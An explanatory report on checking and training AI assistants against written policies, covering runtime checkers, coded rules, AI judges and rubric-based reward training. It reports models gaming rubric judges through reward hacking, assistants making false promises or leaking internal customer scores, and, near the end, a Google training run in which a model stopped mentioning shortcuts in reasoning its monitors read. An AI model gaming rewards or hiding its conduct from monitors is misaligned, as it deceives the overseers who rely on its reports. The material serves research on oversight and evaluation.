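Suppose an assistant succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that four attempts all succeed is

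0.9⁴ = 0.656, or about 66%.

For ten attempts, the figure is about 35%. A company handles the same kind of request thousands of times, so an assistant that looks good in one demonstration may still treat many customers wrongly. It may also refund one customer and refuse another whose case is identical.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The task's score is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

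pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A task that succeeds in three of four attempts scores 3/4 for k = 1, 3/6 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 4.

Some tasks are harder than others, so repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 64% of attempts. If attempts were independent, its pass^4 (the share of tasks completed in all four attempts) would be only 17%, but it was 46%. On the other 54% of tasks, it succeeded in about a third of attempts. With one trial run, a company can find a task that always fails, but it is more likely to miss one that fails occasionally.

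Known answers are useful for testing an assistant only if it hasn't seen them. In December 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's demonstration file contained examples from the test.

### A second model that checks each change

GPT-5.4's 46% is the result of a written policy alone. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, added a second model that checks the assistant's actions before they take effect. (Their system is unrelated to Fujitsu's contract checker of the same name.) It works as follows:

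1. In advance, a model turns the policy into a checklist for each kind of action that changes a record. The checklist for booking a flight includes offering insurance and getting the customer's agreement to the full details.
2. When the assistant tries to make such a change, the software holds it back. The assistant can look up information without a check.
3. The second model reads the proposed change, the conversation, the policy and the checklist. Its instructions are to trust facts from the company's records over the customer's claims.
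4. It marks each item on the checklist as met or not met, then passes or blocks the change. The policy takes priority over the checklist, so one unmet item does not always lead to a block.
5. If it blocks the change, it tells the assistant what is missing, such as the offer of insurance. The assistant can then put this right and try again.

The researchers tested three assistants on 50 airline tasks, four times each. In 24 tasks the policy required a refusal, and in the other 26 it permitted a change if the assistant followed the right procedure. Each assistant's checker ran on the same model as the assistant, so the gains cannot be explained by the checker using a stronger model.

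| Assistant | Pass^4, policy alone | Pass^4, with checker | Refusal tasks passed all four times, of 24 | Permitted changes passed all four times, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 58% | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

The gains of 12, 6 and 12 points (six, three and six tasks) came almost entirely from more consistent refusals. Some of the results for individual assistants could be due to chance, but the combined result is statistically significant. With or without the checker, GPT-5.4 completed only 5 of the 26 permitted changes correctly in all four attempts. An airline that added the checker would wrongly grant fewer requests but would still mishandle many legitimate ones.

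Kang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 review its own proposed changes using the same policy and checklist. This raised its pass^4 by only 4 points, compared with 12 for the separate checker. The checker also needed to see the conversation. When a version without the checklist saw only the record of the assistant's actions, none of 104 attempts at permitted changes succeeded, because the checker could not tell whether the customer had agreed.

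Customers may falsely claim to have approval, as some users did in the tests of permission rules for résumé screening. When customers falsely said that a supervisor had approved a forbidden request, GPT-5.4 handled 21 of the 24 refusal tasks correctly on all four attempts with the checker, and 18 without it.

The checklist contained mistakes. The researchers compared it with the airline's 43 rules and found that it fully covered 34, partly covered eight and left out one, which forbids a change of cabin once the passenger has taken any of the flights. The checklist also allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four. The checker had the original policy too, so it could have caught these errors, but Kang and colleagues say the system "raises but does not guarantee" adherence to policy.

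A larger gap is that the system checks only changes to records, so it would not stop the assistant from promising a refund that it never issues. Such statements may be a more common problem than forbidden actions. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 recent models and found false claims in 290 runs but forbidden actions in only 13. In one task, twelve models told a customer the company's internal score for the customer's risk of not renewing. Claude Opus 5.5 committed a violation in 26 of its 120 runs. A checker that examined only changes to records would have missed most of these violations.

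### Guiding the whole conversation

Outside the airline tasks, PolicyGuard helped GPT-5.4 very little. It raised the number of tasks passed all four times by one in retail and one in telecom, out of 114 tasks in each. Telecom is difficult for PolicyGuard because about half of the telecom company's rules concern the order of steps, compared with about one in 20 of the airline's. For example, an assistant has to diagnose a phone fault before correcting it, but it may already have skipped the diagnosis by the time it tries to change the customer's account.

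In August 2026 the same three researchers published *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which describes a checker that reviews the conversation each time the customer writes. A model first converts the policy into a kind of flowchart. During the conversation, the checker finds the first step that the assistant has not completed and gives it instructions for what to do next. Ordinary software, rather than the checker, tracks how far each request has progressed.

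| Pass^4 for GPT-5.4 | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 46% | 60% | 19% |
| PolicyGuard | 58% | 61% | 20% |
| PolicyGuide | 62% | 61% | 61% |

The average across the three companies rose from 42% with the policy alone to 62% with PolicyGuide. Nearly all of the telecom gain depended on checking the conversation earlier. The small retail gain could be due to chance.

Rewriting a policy more clearly may not bring the same benefit without a checker. The researchers tested something close to this by putting the flowchart in the assistant's own prompt and removing the checker. In the airline test, pass^4 rose by only two points. On smaller sets of 40 tasks, it rose from 25% to 32.5% in telecom but fell from 57.5% to 35% in retail. With both the flowchart and the checker, pass^4 reached 67.5% in telecom and 72.5% in retail.

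An assistant can produce a correct final record without following the procedure, and an auditor would count the skipped steps as failures of the control. Two of the researchers therefore wrote separate rules for the order of events in the telecom tasks and applied them to 160 attempts. With PolicyGuide, 56% of attempts both reached the right result and followed every required step, compared with 17.5% with the policy alone and 13% with PolicyGuard.

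PolicyGuide can intercept a forbidden change only once per customer message. If the assistant ignores its advice and immediately tries again, the change goes through. Kang and colleagues call the system an aid, "not a guarantee", and warn companies not to use it as the only control on high-stakes actions. PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation.

### Turning a policy into code

Code can refuse a forbidden change every time the assistant tries to make it. To use code, somebody has to translate the policy into conditions that a program can test. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, had a language model do this for an assistant that controls a car. One rule requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The translated rule works in three steps:

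1. The assistant proposes to turn on the air conditioning, which triggers the rule.
2. The program reads the position of each window and works out where it would be after all the proposed actions.
3. For every window that would be more than 20% open, it requires a command to close it.

If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the program requires the assistant to close the first two. If the assistant also proposes to open every window halfway, the program requires it to close all four.

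The researchers combined rules like this with other coded checks and an AI judge, and tested the system on 30 tasks using Claude Opus 4.8. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 24 tasks, compared with 20 for the organisers' baseline. But it succeeded all three times on only 16 tasks, compared with 15 for the baseline. The checks corrected some bad drafts, but the assistant still wrote a different draft on each attempt, and sometimes no coded rule applied.

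The system did best on tasks that tested whether the assistant would invent facts or abilities, and worst on ambiguous requests. A program can check that the assistant asked a question and that the driver answered yes, but not whether the request was unclear enough to need a question.

The airline policy shows how many rules can be translated. Kang and colleagues classified all 43 by the information needed to check them:

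| Information needed | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed change alone | 14 | A booking can have at most five passengers |
| A company record as well | 10 | A basic economy passenger cannot change flights |
| The conversation | 19 | The customer must agree after seeing the full details |

They treat the 29 rules in the last two rows as ones that a program can't check if it sees only the proposed change. But a program with access to the airline's records could also check the ten in the middle row, for a total of 24 of the 43. Among the other 19, it is fairly easy to tell whether the customer has given a user ID, but harder to tell whether the assistant has made a subjective recommendation.

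Coded checks can also do harm by blocking too much. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, an earlier system that translates the airline's rules into code. It raised GPT-5.4's pass^4 by 6 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 4. With ToolGuard, Claude handled every refusal task correctly all four times, but the number of permitted changes it completed all four times fell from 13 to 5.

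Like Fujitsu's contract checker, the *interwhen* system has a model extract the facts and a program apply the rules. A model translates each rule into code in advance, and in one version a proof checker confirms that the code matches a formal statement of the policy. A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original text. While the assistant works, a copy of the model extracts the facts that the code needs from the conversation. If the assistant keeps breaking a rule after several corrections, the system gives no answer. Bhat and colleagues report that *interwhen* raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-30B, from 32% to 87% on telecom tasks without a simulated customer.

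The proof does not cover how the model extracts facts, so the code will approve a booking if the model wrongly records that the customer agreed. An AI judge could make the same mistake. Separating the two steps at least lets a company tell whether an error came from reading the conversation or applying the rule.

Code can also enforce approval rules, just as it can enforce permission rules in hiring. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested assistants that plan responses to computer security incidents, with and without the written policy in the prompt. Across 200 incidents, adding the policy reduced GPT-5.2's violations only slightly but greatly increased Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Every violation involved an action that needed approval. Code that removed the unapproved actions reduced the risk without reducing how much of the task the assistants covered.

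## An AI judge that checks loan applications against lending policy

Many rules in a bank's lending policy are hard to turn into code, such as a requirement that an application contain an adequate financial analysis. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype in which an AI judge checks applications against such rules. Voboril built it during an internship at Erste Bank in Austria and tested it on real company loan applications, using the bank's real policy.

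### From policy to verdicts

Account managers at the bank prepare the applications, which cover the borrower's finances, the risks and the collateral (property the bank can claim if the borrower doesn't repay). The main policy has 50 pages and 90 numbered paragraphs. An annex lists 16 policy exceptions, which the bank may permit if they are declared in the application.

The checker uses Claude Opus 4.8 in two steps:

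1. **Extraction.** The model reads one paragraph of the policy at a time and decides whether it requires something of the application's content. It discards paragraphs about other matters, such as who may approve a loan. It then looks for the required information in sample applications and discards the paragraph if none of them has a place for it. It writes each remaining requirement as a structured rule, with its conditions and exceptions.
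2. **Verification.** The model takes one rule and one application, and returns a verdict with evidence from the application.

An expert can correct the extracted rules before anyone uses them, and the bank can reuse them until the policy changes. But if account managers habitually leave out something the policy requires, the sample applications may lack it too, and comparing the rules with those samples could lead the checker to discard the rule that would have exposed the omission.

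Voboril ran the extraction five times. Each run produced 34 to 36 rules. Of the 37 different rules found across the runs, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical.

### Results on eleven applications

For the verification, Voboril kept the 36 rules that had appeared in at least three runs and applied them to 11 applications, for a total of 396 checks.

| Verdict | Checks |
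|---|---|
| Compliant, or the rule does not apply | 290 |
| Policy exception | 41 |
| Non-compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Needs manual review | 2 |

The bank already knew of 13 policy exceptions in these applications, and the checker flagged 11 of them. In one miss, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application had already declared the exception. Clearer instructions might prevent that mistake. In the other, the application lacked covenants for the new loan, which are promises by the borrower, such as keeping its debts below a certain level. The application listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine which loan they applied to.

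The checker also found problems that earlier reviewers had overlooked, including missing collateral and a blank environmental risk section. An expert helped examine selected findings. One finding they accepted, that an industry risk analysis was missing, was true only of the files the model had received, which left out some relevant documents.

The checker caught 11 of the 13 exceptions, or 85%, but with so few cases the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 98%. People had already noticed all 13, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the checker finds exceptions that people miss.

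Voboril acknowledges that the checker wrongly flagged some rules and tended to flag too much, but did not count the false alarms, because classifying every finding would have taken too much expert time. The 106 verdicts other than "compliant" come to nearly ten per application, though several may concern the same problem. Without knowing how many were false, the bank cannot tell whether the checker would save its reviewers time. Voboril concludes that the checker can support reviewers but cannot replace a full manual review.

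### What a flag is worth

Before relying on any AI judge, an organisation needs to know its catch rate (the share of breaches it flags), its false-alarm rate (the share of compliant outputs it flags) and how often it repeats its own verdicts. Suppose a company has 1,000 outputs, of which 20 break its policy. Its judge catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- breaches flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18
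- breaches missed: 20 − 18 = 2
- compliant outputs flagged: 980 × 0.05 = 49

Of the 67 outputs the judge flags, only 18 (27%) breach the policy. A manager who treated the 6.7% flag rate as the breach rate would get a figure more than three times the true rate of 2%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct this with a formula that statisticians developed for imperfect screening tests. Let p be the true breach rate, f the flagged share, c the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate. The flagged share combines real breaches and false alarms:

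f = c × p + a × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (f − a) / (c − a) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, or 2%.

The manager can calculate f from the judge's verdicts, but not c or a. To estimate c and a, experts have to label a sample of outputs that includes both breaches and compliant work, then compare their labels with the judge's verdicts.

When breaches are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate makes the estimated breach rate badly wrong. If the experts' sample gave a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5%, the formula would give a breach rate of 3.1%. At 6% it would give 0.8%, and at 7% it would give a negative number. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 audit of AI product and film recommendations, applied the same correction with only three labelled examples of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

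Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled compliant outputs, more than the company in the example has. The correction is therefore worthwhile mainly when a judge examines far more work than people could read. With 1,000 outputs, experts would do better to check all 67 flagged ones and a random sample of the other 933. If a sample of 300 contained no breaches, the judge would probably have missed no more than about nine, which would put the true breach rate between 1.8% and 2.7%.

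The labels also go out of date. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates measured on one model's outputs can badly distort the correction for another model's outputs, especially if the judge is weak. A company that changes the model writing its outputs should therefore label a new sample, even if it keeps the same judge.

False-alarm rates can be far higher than 5%. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to check for violations of four rules in a simulated flight-booking service, such as the rule that the assistant must get explicit confirmation before changing a booking. People labelled 207 cases and found violations in 20%, while the judge had flagged 77%. The judge missed 4 violations and raised 121 false alarms, so its catch rate was about 90%, as in the example above, but its false-alarm rate was about 73%. The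 researchers then rescored their results with coded checks.

### Whether a judge repeats its verdicts

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026), who works for the hiring software company Workday, tested whether AI judges give the same answer when they judge the same text repeatedly. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, wrote a total of 320 performance reviews and statements of career goals for invented employees. The same models then judged every text 90 times, on a setting meant to make their answers as repeatable as possible.

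Some rules were mechanical, such as a 200-word limit, and others needed judgement, such as a requirement for a constructive tone. For both kinds, the judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time on average. Their verdicts were slightly less stable on the mechanical rules, even though those rules had a definite right answer. The smallest model was less reliable on rules that combined several conditions, and its agreement fell to 88.6% on one of them.

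The reasons were much less consistent than the verdicts. The table shows how often a judge gave its most common reason for a verdict on the same text.

| Rule | Kind | Runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance review has at most 200 words | Mechanical | 19% |
| Career statement is within its word limit | Mechanical | 30% |
| Review includes at least two project examples | Mechanical | 96% |
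| Career statement is action-oriented | Judgement | 35% |
| Review has a constructive tone | Judgement | 71% |
| Career statement has a punchy slogan | Judgement | 83% |

A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times. At most one count is right, so an auditor who relied on the judge's written reason could be using an invented number. Changing reasons are less worrying for rules that require judgement, because two runs can cite different verbs as evidence that a statement is action-oriented and both be right. Shergadwala recommends using code for every rule that code can check and keeping AI judges for the rest.

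The study measured consistency, not accuracy, and a judge that passes everything would be perfectly consistent while missing every breach. Not every judge will be this consistent on harder material. GPT-4.1 often changed its answers when it checked contracts against a company's playbook. Voboril reports five runs of the extraction step but only one of the verification step, so nobody knows how many of the 396 loan verdicts would change on a second run.

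### How the wording of a rubric changes the judge

The same model can judge well with one rubric and poorly with another. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that accepts returned electronics for 30 days and an assistant that writes a fluent answer promising 60. If the rubric requires only that an answer be "helpful, factual, and clear", the judge may give this one a high score.

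The researchers, who work for Amazon, tested two repairs. The first kept only criteria on which the responses people preferred usually scored higher. Two responses often differ in length, for instance, but people may prefer the longer one only about half the time. Dropping such criteria raised the judge's agreement with people's preferences from 65.0% to 68.6% of pairs.

The second repair was to rewrite criteria that were easy to exploit. One model wrote responses meant to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose, the judge scored them, and another model decided which high scores were undeserved. The rewrites specified when a criterion applied, listed features that should earn no credit, capped the score for serious faults, or replaced abstract words with things a judge can observe. In the shop's case, a criterion might cap the score at 3 out of 10 for any answer that gives a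 different return period from the policy's.

Rewriting reduced the share of attempts that fooled the judge from 46.4% to 36.0%, and different judges agreed almost as often as before. It did not make the judge better at predicting people's preferences. The figures are rough, because people who checked the high scores that the model had labeled undeserved agreed with the label about 73% of the time.

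More precise wording can make a judge easier to fool. The researchers' original rubric was more vulnerable than some vaguer ones because its detail gave the attacking model a clear target. That weakness would matter more if a developer used the judge's scores as rewards in training. The method was also not designed for hard limits such as the 30 days, so a shop would do better to check those separately.

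### Errors the judge shares with the author

People wrote the loan applications that Claude checked. If account managers began drafting them with Claude, it might overlook the same things when checking an application as it did when drafting it.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how much AI judges favor their own outputs, using rules that a program can verify so that the right verdicts were known. When an output broke a rule, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it. The worst case was GPT-5 on programming tests, which was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. One plausible reason is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing the code misunderstands it again when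 judging. The effect was much weaker for simple writing instructions such as "no commas", where it was statistically significant for only two of twelve judges.

Hiding who wrote each answer does not seem to reduce an AI judge's bias toward its own answers by much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding who wrote each answer changed the size of this bias by only about 8%.

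A company could use a judge from another developer, but models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models were more alike. Errors were also strongly correlated among 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

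Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91 to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that level, if one of them is wrong on 8 items out of 100, another will be wrong on about five of the same items. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

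n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than their average of 92% when judging alone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent judges, and that the best single judge did as well as the whole panel or better.

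A second model can still find errors the first one missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the best outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model was no better than Claude at checking Claude's work.

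A judge can still be useful when it shares a model with the system it checks. The airline checker PolicyGuard ran on the same model as the assistant it supervised and still made refusals more consistent. But a company should measure how often the judge catches errors its own model makes, because the judge may do better on errors that people plant.

### When the alternative is no review

An imperfect judge is most useful where nobody would otherwise read most of the outputs. In the example with 1,000 outputs, suppose an expert can read only 67. The 67 that the judge flagged include 18 breaches, whereas 67 picked at random would include one or two on average.

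That advantage depends on the false-alarm rate. At the 73% rate Mishra and colleagues found, the judge would flag about 730 of the 1,000 outputs. An expert with time to review 67 of those would again see only one or two breaches, so the judge would be hardly better than chance.

Erste Bank is in a different position because its staff already review applications. The checker can improve their reviews, as it did when it found the missing collateral. It could also make them worse if staff read less carefully wherever they see the word "compliant", much as participants in the hiring experiment followed biased recommendations. Voboril did not measure whether reviewers found more problems with the checker than without it. The bank could test this by giving applications with known faults to two groups of reviewers and showing the checker's verdicts to only one group.

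## Training a model on written criteria

A developer can also use an AI judge's verdicts to train the model that produced the outputs. An instruction in the system prompt works only while it is there, and the model must process it again for every request. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, so the model can follow a rule without having it in the prompt. Whether it does depends on what the training rewarded, which may differ from the written rule.

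### From a checklist to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, its output receives a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. For code, the reward can come from running tests. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics instead, for questions in medicine and science that no program could mark. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The method has five steps:

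1. **Write criteria.** For each of about 20,000 questions in each field, a model turned a reference answer into a rubric. For a patient with dangerously acidic blood, one criterion was that the answer should explain why doctors correct only part of the problem at first.
2. **Generate answers.** The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question.
3. **Mark them.** An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, assessed each answer against the rubric.
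4. **Combine the marks** into a single reward.
5. **Update the model.** Training made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The simplest way to combine the marks is a weighted average. If criterion j has weight w<sub>j</sub>, and c<sub>j</sub> is 1 when the judge accepts the criterion and 0 when it does not, the reward is

r = Σ w<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub> / Σ w<sub>j</sub>.

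Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A law firm could use the same weights to train a model to draft a clause limiting a supplier's liability.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps liability at one year's fees | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exempts breaches of confidentiality from the cap | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Defines "fees" | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

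Draft A scores (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65 and draft B scores (1.0 + 0.7) / 2.0 = 0.85. If these were the only two drafts, the average would be 0.75, and training would make drafts like B more likely.

An average allows trade-offs that a policy may forbid. A draft that capped liability at ten years' fees but met the other two criteria would still earn 0.5. If the one-year limit is absolute, the firm should give any draft that breaks it a reward of zero.

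### How much the rubrics helped

The best version of the method gave the judge the whole rubric and let it weigh the criteria itself in a single score from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted average. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with training on scores from a judge that had no rubric. The rubric version did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

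GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain there may reflect that model's grading biases. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more trustworthy, because its questions have fixed answers.

Neither test covers hiring, law or accounting, but researchers are starting to apply the idea closer to those fields. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), written for a conference on AI in finance, discusses rewarding agents with rubrics that draw on experts' feedback.

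In a further experiment, which shows what a company would need to supply, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's direct score | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
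| AI-written rubric, made from reference answers | 35.9% |

The AI-written rubrics did as well as the human-written ones, but only when the model writing them had a good answer to work from. A law firm could perhaps give the model clauses its partners had approved, and an accounting department could give it reconciliations that an auditor had checked in detail.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list of general criteria for every question, such as whether the answer was concise and correct. It did worse than rubrics written for each question because it left out what each question required. Most company policies are like the fixed list, so someone would have to work out what the policy requires for each task before training a model on it.

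### Training on a developer's general principles

Developers also train models on broad principles meant to apply to every task. Anthropic introduced the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using short written principles. In the second, a model chose which of two answers better followed the principles, and those choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

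In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document. The company now believes a model needs to understand the reasons for a rule, according to VICE's *Claude’s Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document a crucial part of training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

OpenAI introduced a related method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. Its researchers put safety rules in a model's prompt and collected answers whose reasoning referred to those rules. They then removed the rules from the prompt and trained the model on the answers, so it would learn to recall the relevant rule and reason about it. Finally, they trained the model further using rewards from a judge model that could read the rules.

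Models have become better at keeping to such principles. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports on researchers who divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 rules and tried to get Claude models to break them. Newer models trained on the constitution broke far fewer rules than older models, though they still occasionally used fabricated data. The newer models also differed in other ways, so the constitution may not explain all of the improvement. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports mixed results on its standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5.

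General principles can't replace a company's own policy. Training a model to be honest doesn't teach it that a firm caps liability at one year's fees. General principles can also conflict with a company's policy. Semafor gives the example of a company that instructs the model to lie, so the model must break either its honesty rules or its rule about following the company's instructions.

### When the judge accepts something it should reject

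In the liability clause example, suppose draft A mentions confidentiality elsewhere and the judge wrongly counts this as an exemption from the cap. Draft A then earns 1.0, draft B still earns 0.85, and the average rises to 0.925. Because draft A scores above the average, training makes drafts like it more likely, and the model learns to mention confidentiality without providing the exemption. People can correct a wrong verdict when they use a judge only to check finished work, but in training the same error can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

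*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error.

Random errors in a judge's scores tend to cancel out over many answers, but bias does not. If the judge favours long answers, or answers containing assurances that they are correct, the model can score higher by writing that way without improving the work.

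Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they asked three stronger models whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. They counted the judge as wrong only if all three disagreed with it.

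| Field | Wrong share of new acceptances, GPT-4o-mini | Wrong share of new acceptances, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, most of the apparent new successes were false. Before training, this judge wrongly accepted about 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science. A developer would have had little warning from those figures, because training pushes the model towards answers that the judge wrongly accepts. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

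Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 wrong acceptances. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it had only implied or had left out. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a passage on the right topic, as with draft A. Both judges made these errors in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many overall.

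### A correct verdict on an incomplete rubric

Using a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with that judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three evaluating models to compare the trained model's answers with its answers from before training. The evaluators preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

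The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on checking that a statement was true or that something was absent. Longer answers could earn more of the listed points, and they also contained more false claims. These changes occurred together, but the study did not test whether different weights would have prevented them.

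The same imbalance would affect contracts. A rubric can list the ten protections a client wants, but it's hard to list every harmful sentence a model might add. Gunjal and colleagues included criteria for common mistakes in their rubrics, but removing those criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes will matter.

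Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination of field and judge only once, and the evaluators were also AI models, which may share the judges' blind spots. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weaker judge on models two and four times as large and found much the same pattern.

### Detecting the problem during training

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when training had stopped helping, using only the model itself. They had it write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. For one token, the gap is

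ln(probability without the rubric) − ln(probability with the rubric).

If the probabilities are 40% and 50%, the gap is about −0.22. If training raises the first to 45%, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap of zero would mean the model no longer needed the text. In all four runs, the average gap stopped improving within 100 training steps of the peak in the three evaluators' scores. The gap measures whether the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't be used to detect omissions in the rubric.

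*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger judge to monitor training. It looks for a widening gap between the two judges' scores, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient. To counter a widening gap, it randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the model doesn't train against the same checklist every time. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins, much as the Amazon researchers rewrote criteria that were easy to exploit.

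### Google's accidental penalty

A reward can also change what a model discloses. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether the model cheated. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

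Google's safety report adds some detail, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common during training. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled:

1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, so the penalty probably caused it to stop mentioning them in the other run. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

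It would be easy to make the same mistake with a bookkeeping model. Suppose a judge lowers the reward whenever the model's notes admit that it could not find an invoice. The model can then get a higher reward by finding the invoice or by leaving out the admission, and leaving it out is usually easier. The company would lose the note showing its accountant where to look.

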